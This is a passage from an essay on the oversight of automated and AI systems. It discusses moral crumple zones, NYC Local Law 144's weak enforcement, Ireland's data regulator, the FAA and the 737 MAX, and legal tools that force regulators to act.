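The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose instruments were confusing during the 1979 accident.

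A later prosecution fits her argument. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their growing complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

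The driver was inattentive, and Elish's argument does not depend on every operator being innocent. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself, which people do badly. The benefits officer is in a similar position. If a claimant loses their home because of a decision she glanced at for a minute, the file will show that she approved it but probably not that she had a quota.

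The reply to Elish is that better design can give reviewers the control that their responsibility implies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that meaningful control requires a system that responds to the human's reasons and whose behaviour can be traced to someone who understood it and could influence it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an interdisciplinary framework, likewise treats effective oversight as dependent on the technology and the organisation as well as the individual. The example of the Allegheny County workers suggests that this is achievable.

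This is a good reply where the employer will pay for it. In the quota example, full control would require five officers instead of one, and many organisations automate decisions to avoid such costs. If an agency cannot afford to review every case properly, it can review a sample properly, publish the error rate and tell claimants that nobody has checked the rest. It should also record who set the quota, so that an investigator can question the manager who allowed three minutes a case as well as the officer who had to meet that limit.

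## Why powers go unused, and rules that make bodies act

Public agencies can end up like the benefits officer, with the authority to correct a decision but little chance of using it. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has been able to penalise employers that use hiring software without testing it for bias since July 2023, but it has rarely done so.

### New York City's hiring-software law

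New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer cannot use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and what it will assess.

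The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the ratio and does not ban a tool if its ratio is low.

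The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so one tool could cost an employer roughly $547,500 a year. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to make the employer comply.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out under the law. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites and profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

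These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices employers sent only to applicants, and the sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. More importantly, nobody outside a company could tell whether the law applied to it. A missing report may mean the employer is hiding an audit, has never done one or does not need one, which the study calls "null compliance".

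The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 60 per cent is probably not covered, while one that gives the same score 40 per cent and two other criteria 30 per cent each is covered. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their decision. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

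Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. A low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while an employer that posts no report faces a penalty only if the city notices. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

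The law did have some effect. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City to comply. It's hard to tell whether this made its hiring more or less fair, because nobody has to publish the bias of the human recruiters who took over.

### What the state auditors found

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. On its public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit or a notice. But applicants who never received a notice usually can't tell that a tool was used.

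In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

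The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. All 32 had published an audit, so even a perfect review would have missed employers that ignored the law entirely.

*Null Compliance* attributes the weak enforcement partly to a lack of power to investigate proactively. That seems wrong, or at least overstated. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department also had an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office but seldom used it (Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)).

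Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach".

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and examine audits more closely. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to create a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. The main weakness therefore remains, because better complaint handling does little for applicants who do not know they have grounds to complain.

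A new commissioner has since made the department much more aggressive in other areas. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) reported an authorised headcount of 561, the highest in the department's history, and listed settlements including $5 million from three delivery apps, but he did not mention Local Law 144. The department may yet turn to that law, since in November WilmerHale named algorithmic decision-making among his priorities and advised companies to list their hiring tools.

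### Ireland and the technology companies

Ireland's Data Protection Commission can impose far larger penalties, and critics have accused it of similar reluctance. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have their main EU base in Ireland. The commission can fine them up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover and order them to stop using people's data.

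In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98 per cent of 164 major cross-border cases before Ireland's Data Protection Commission were still unresolved. The commission disputed the count. Its fines have since passed €4 billion, more than any other European regulator has imposed under the GDPR, but it imposed some of the largest under pressure from other regulators, who sit with it on the European Data Protection Board. The board can overrule a national authority. The commission proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and the fine rose to €225 million after the board intervened. The commission's draft decision in a case against Meta contained no fine, but the case ended in 2023 with a record fine of €1.2 billion.

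The commission defends its slowness by saying that a hasty decision would not survive an appeal. This is a serious point, because the companies have appealed most of the largest fines, and Ireland cannot collect the money until the appeals end. Critics suspect that the government is protecting an industry that provides many jobs and much of the country's corporate tax. In 2025 the government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of the three commissioners. Neither the industry's economic importance nor the appointment proves why any particular case was slow.

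### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA has blocking power, because no airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the agency certifies its design. But the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this programme while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

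The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39 per cent of the employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure.

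In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA's own analysis then estimated that the fleet could suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but it told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the EU had done so.

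Before the first crash, the FAA failed mostly because it did not understand what it was approving. After the crash, it had the information and authority to act but still waited. Delegation explains the lack of understanding much better than it explains the delay.

### Why agencies hold back

| Cause | Clearest example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | New York City's department received a new law and no new money | More funding, or fewer duties |
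| Dependence on the company's knowledge | The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers | In-house experts and independent tests |
| Political pressure | Critics allege it in Ireland, without proof | Secure terms of office, published reasons and outside review |
| Unclear standards | Employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers them | A more precise rule |
| Fear of losing in court | Irish officials spent years making decisions safe from appeal | Clearer powers, and leaders who tolerate some defeats |

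Hiring more staff will not help much if the problem is an unclear standard. The city's rules for Local Law 144, for example, leave it to auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Auditors can even choose whether to calculate the impact ratio for each job or for all jobs together. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool advances 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6, but if the auditor merges the data, the tool has advanced 80 of each sex and the ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) finds that the city's guidance does not address which method to use and that its worked example appears to merge all the data. An inspector who suspected bias in the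 first job would struggle to prove that the employer's audit was wrong.

Illinois set a firmer standard. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, its civil rights law has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they publish anything.

Fear of losing is harder to observe, because the evidence is cases that nobody brought. Losing a large case publicly wastes years of an official's work, whereas never bringing it usually has no consequences for the official. An agency that has never lost in court is probably passing up some good cases. Jesse Eisinger's *The Chickenshit Club* (2017), a book about American prosecutors and corporate crime, takes its title from a speech James Comey gave as the new chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He asked which of his staff had never lost a trial, and called those who raised their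 hands the chickenshit club.

The term "regulatory capture" should mean something narrower than all of this, though people often use it that broadly. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, partly because each company has far more at stake than any member of the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), ask for evidence that an industry intended to shift policy away from the public interest and succeeded. By that test, New York City's department looks under-resourced rather than captured. The FAA is a closer case because Boeing did influence its decisions, but many officials may simply have trusted engineers who knew more than they did.

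### Persuasion backed by penalties

An agency that rarely uses its harshest power may still be doing its job well. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that regulators should start with persuasion and become harsher only if a company does not cooperate. They picture the options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base because regulators should use it most. The levels above it are, in ascending order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and its permanent loss. When the company improves, the regulator should move back down.

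Persuasion is cheap, and companies that mean to comply may resent being treated as criminals. But Ayres and Braithwaite think persuasion works because the company knows penalties will follow if it refuses, so a regulator with a wide range of penalties can rely more on persuasion.

This works only if officials can tell whether the company has complied, deal with it repeatedly so that cooperation today earns better treatment later, and have several steps available between a warning letter and a penalty that would ruin it. The company must also believe that officials would take those steps. Mayuga's education-first approach resembles the base of the pyramid, but her department could not detect most violations, so employers had little reason to fear the next level.

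A penalty deters nobody if it is too severe to use. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this point and use it to argue for intermediate steps, since an agency that can only revoke a licence will almost never find an offence bad enough to justify doing so. Suppose withdrawing a model would cost its developer $500 million, but the developer thinks the chance of withdrawal is one in 1,000. By the deterrence condition, the expected cost of that threat is $500,000. A $20 million fine with a one-in-four chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $5 million, ten times as much.

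After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected aircraft for about three weeks. It also took an intermediate step, barring Boeing from making more than 38 737 MAX jets a month until quality improved. The cap cost Boeing money every month but did not strand passengers, so the agency could keep it in place for well over a year.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), raise a different objection, that climbing step by step can be too slow when the potential harm is catastrophic. In the inspector's case, an agency that began with a friendly letter would still have been waiting for a reply when the developer released the model. Officials need to start near the top in such cases. The argument for persuasion applies mainly to faults the company can correct in time, such as those in paperwork or monitoring.

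Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators on friendly terms with companies would become too close to them. They proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same right to sue, so that someone else could act if the regulator would not.

### Replies, deadlines and automatic consequences

Action-forcing rules work more directly, by making inaction illegal, expensive or at least visible. The mildest kind is a mandatory reply, such as the US transportation secretary's duty to answer accident investigators. Similarly, if an inquest in England or Wales reveals a continuing danger, the coroner must write to someone who can reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to say what they will do or why they will do nothing. Recipients are not allowed to ignore the warning, but there is no penalty for failing to reply,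 many have not replied, and those who do can send a paragraph of boilerplate.

A stronger rule is to set a deadline for decisions. Privacy campaigners filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and the Irish commission did not announce its decisions until January 2023. From April 2027, an EU regulation adopted in 2025 will generally give the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision in cross-border cases, with up to 12 more for complex ones. But officials rushing to meet a deadline may drop the most difficult part of a case or decide too early, as the FDA's approvals just before its deadlines suggest.

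A deadline works better if missing it has a consequence. In 1984 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages, ending in May 1990. If the agency failed to set the last standards, companies would automatically lose the right to put the untreated waste in landfills. Lawyers call this a "hammer". Companies that might have lobbied for delay now needed the agency to finish. The agency met the final deadline, but a court later found parts of that rule unlawful, and the rush may have contributed. An automatic suspension can also punish a company for official delays it cannot control.

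### Letting outsiders force a decision

A right to complain makes an agency respond to people outside it. Under the GDPR, anyone can complain about the use of their data and can go to court if the regulator does not deal with the complaint or report on it within three months. This helps people whose cases officials would otherwise ignore, but it lets complainants decide how staff spend their time. One man sent Austria's regulator 77 complaints in about 20 months, and it refused to handle the latest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that the number of complaints alone did not justify the refusal and that the regulator had to show he was abusing the system.

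Private lawsuits can bypass the agency. Since 2008, Illinois has let people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. They can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless one, without showing any further injury. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, more than most regulators could have collected. Local Law 144 creates no comparable right, though it preserves existing rights to sue.

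The Illinois law also shows that the threat of damages can be large enough to make companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan was a separate violation, and the burger chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion for having them clock in by fingerprint. The following year, legislators limited damages to one award per person.

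Courts can also review an agency's refusal to act. In 1999, environmental groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and it refused in 2003. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that the agency's reasons had nothing to do with the test in the statute, which was whether the gases endangered the public. The agency had to reconsider and give a lawful reason if it refused again, but the court did not order it to regulate. In 2009, the agency found that the gases did endanger the public.

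American judges are much less willing to review a decision not to pursue a particular offender. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs in executions, a use it had never approved. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally leave such choices to the agency. A US oversight body that declined to investigate a particular AI developer would therefore be fairly safe from review unless a statute specified when it must act. European law can be stricter. In January 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the European Data Protection Board's power to make Ireland's Data Protection Commission widen an investigation of Meta.

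Protected funding keeps an agency from blaming inaction on a lack of money, and keeps opponents from causing inaction through the annual budget. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes its budget from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, so that Congress cannot cut off its money each year at the banks' request. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, however, the bureau's new acting director told the Federal Reserve that he needed no money for the next quarter, and Congress later cut the cap by almost half. Protected funding would have helped Mayuga's department, which wanted the money, but it cannot make unwilling leaders use their budget. It also weakens democratic control over an agency that is doing its job badly.

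### The case for leaving officials a choice

Agencies have limited staff, so forcing one to act on one matter takes staff from another. In November 2000 the US Fish and Wildlife Service stopped almost all new listings of endangered species for the rest of its financial year, because court orders and settlements had used up the money. Many of these were about mapping habitat for species already on the list. The lawsuits enforced real legal duties, but their combined effect was to leave unlisted species without protection.

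Choosing inspection targets well can also prevent more harm than adding inspectors. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied workplace inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The agency had chosen some workplaces at random, which let the researchers measure the effect of inspections. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used a statistical model to pick the workplaces. It could not have done so under a rule that made it answer complaints in the order they arrived.

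This argument strongly supports letting officials choose which cases to pursue, but it does little to justify letting them pursue none or keep their reasons secret. New York City's department had discretion over where to look and mostly used it to wait for complaints.

A legislature can restrict the duty to act to a small number of serious findings. In the earlier example, an agency learned of 30 planned releases a year and could examine 12. Suppose three of the 30 models exceed a safety limit. The law could hold up those three releases until the agency gives a reasoned decision, and set a deadline so that developers do not wait indefinitely. Officials could still choose the other nine releases they examine. Under this rule, the inspector's note would have stopped the release by default. But the legislature or the agency would have to set the safety limit, because a developer that set its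 own, as SB 53 allows, could raise it to avoid triggering the duty.
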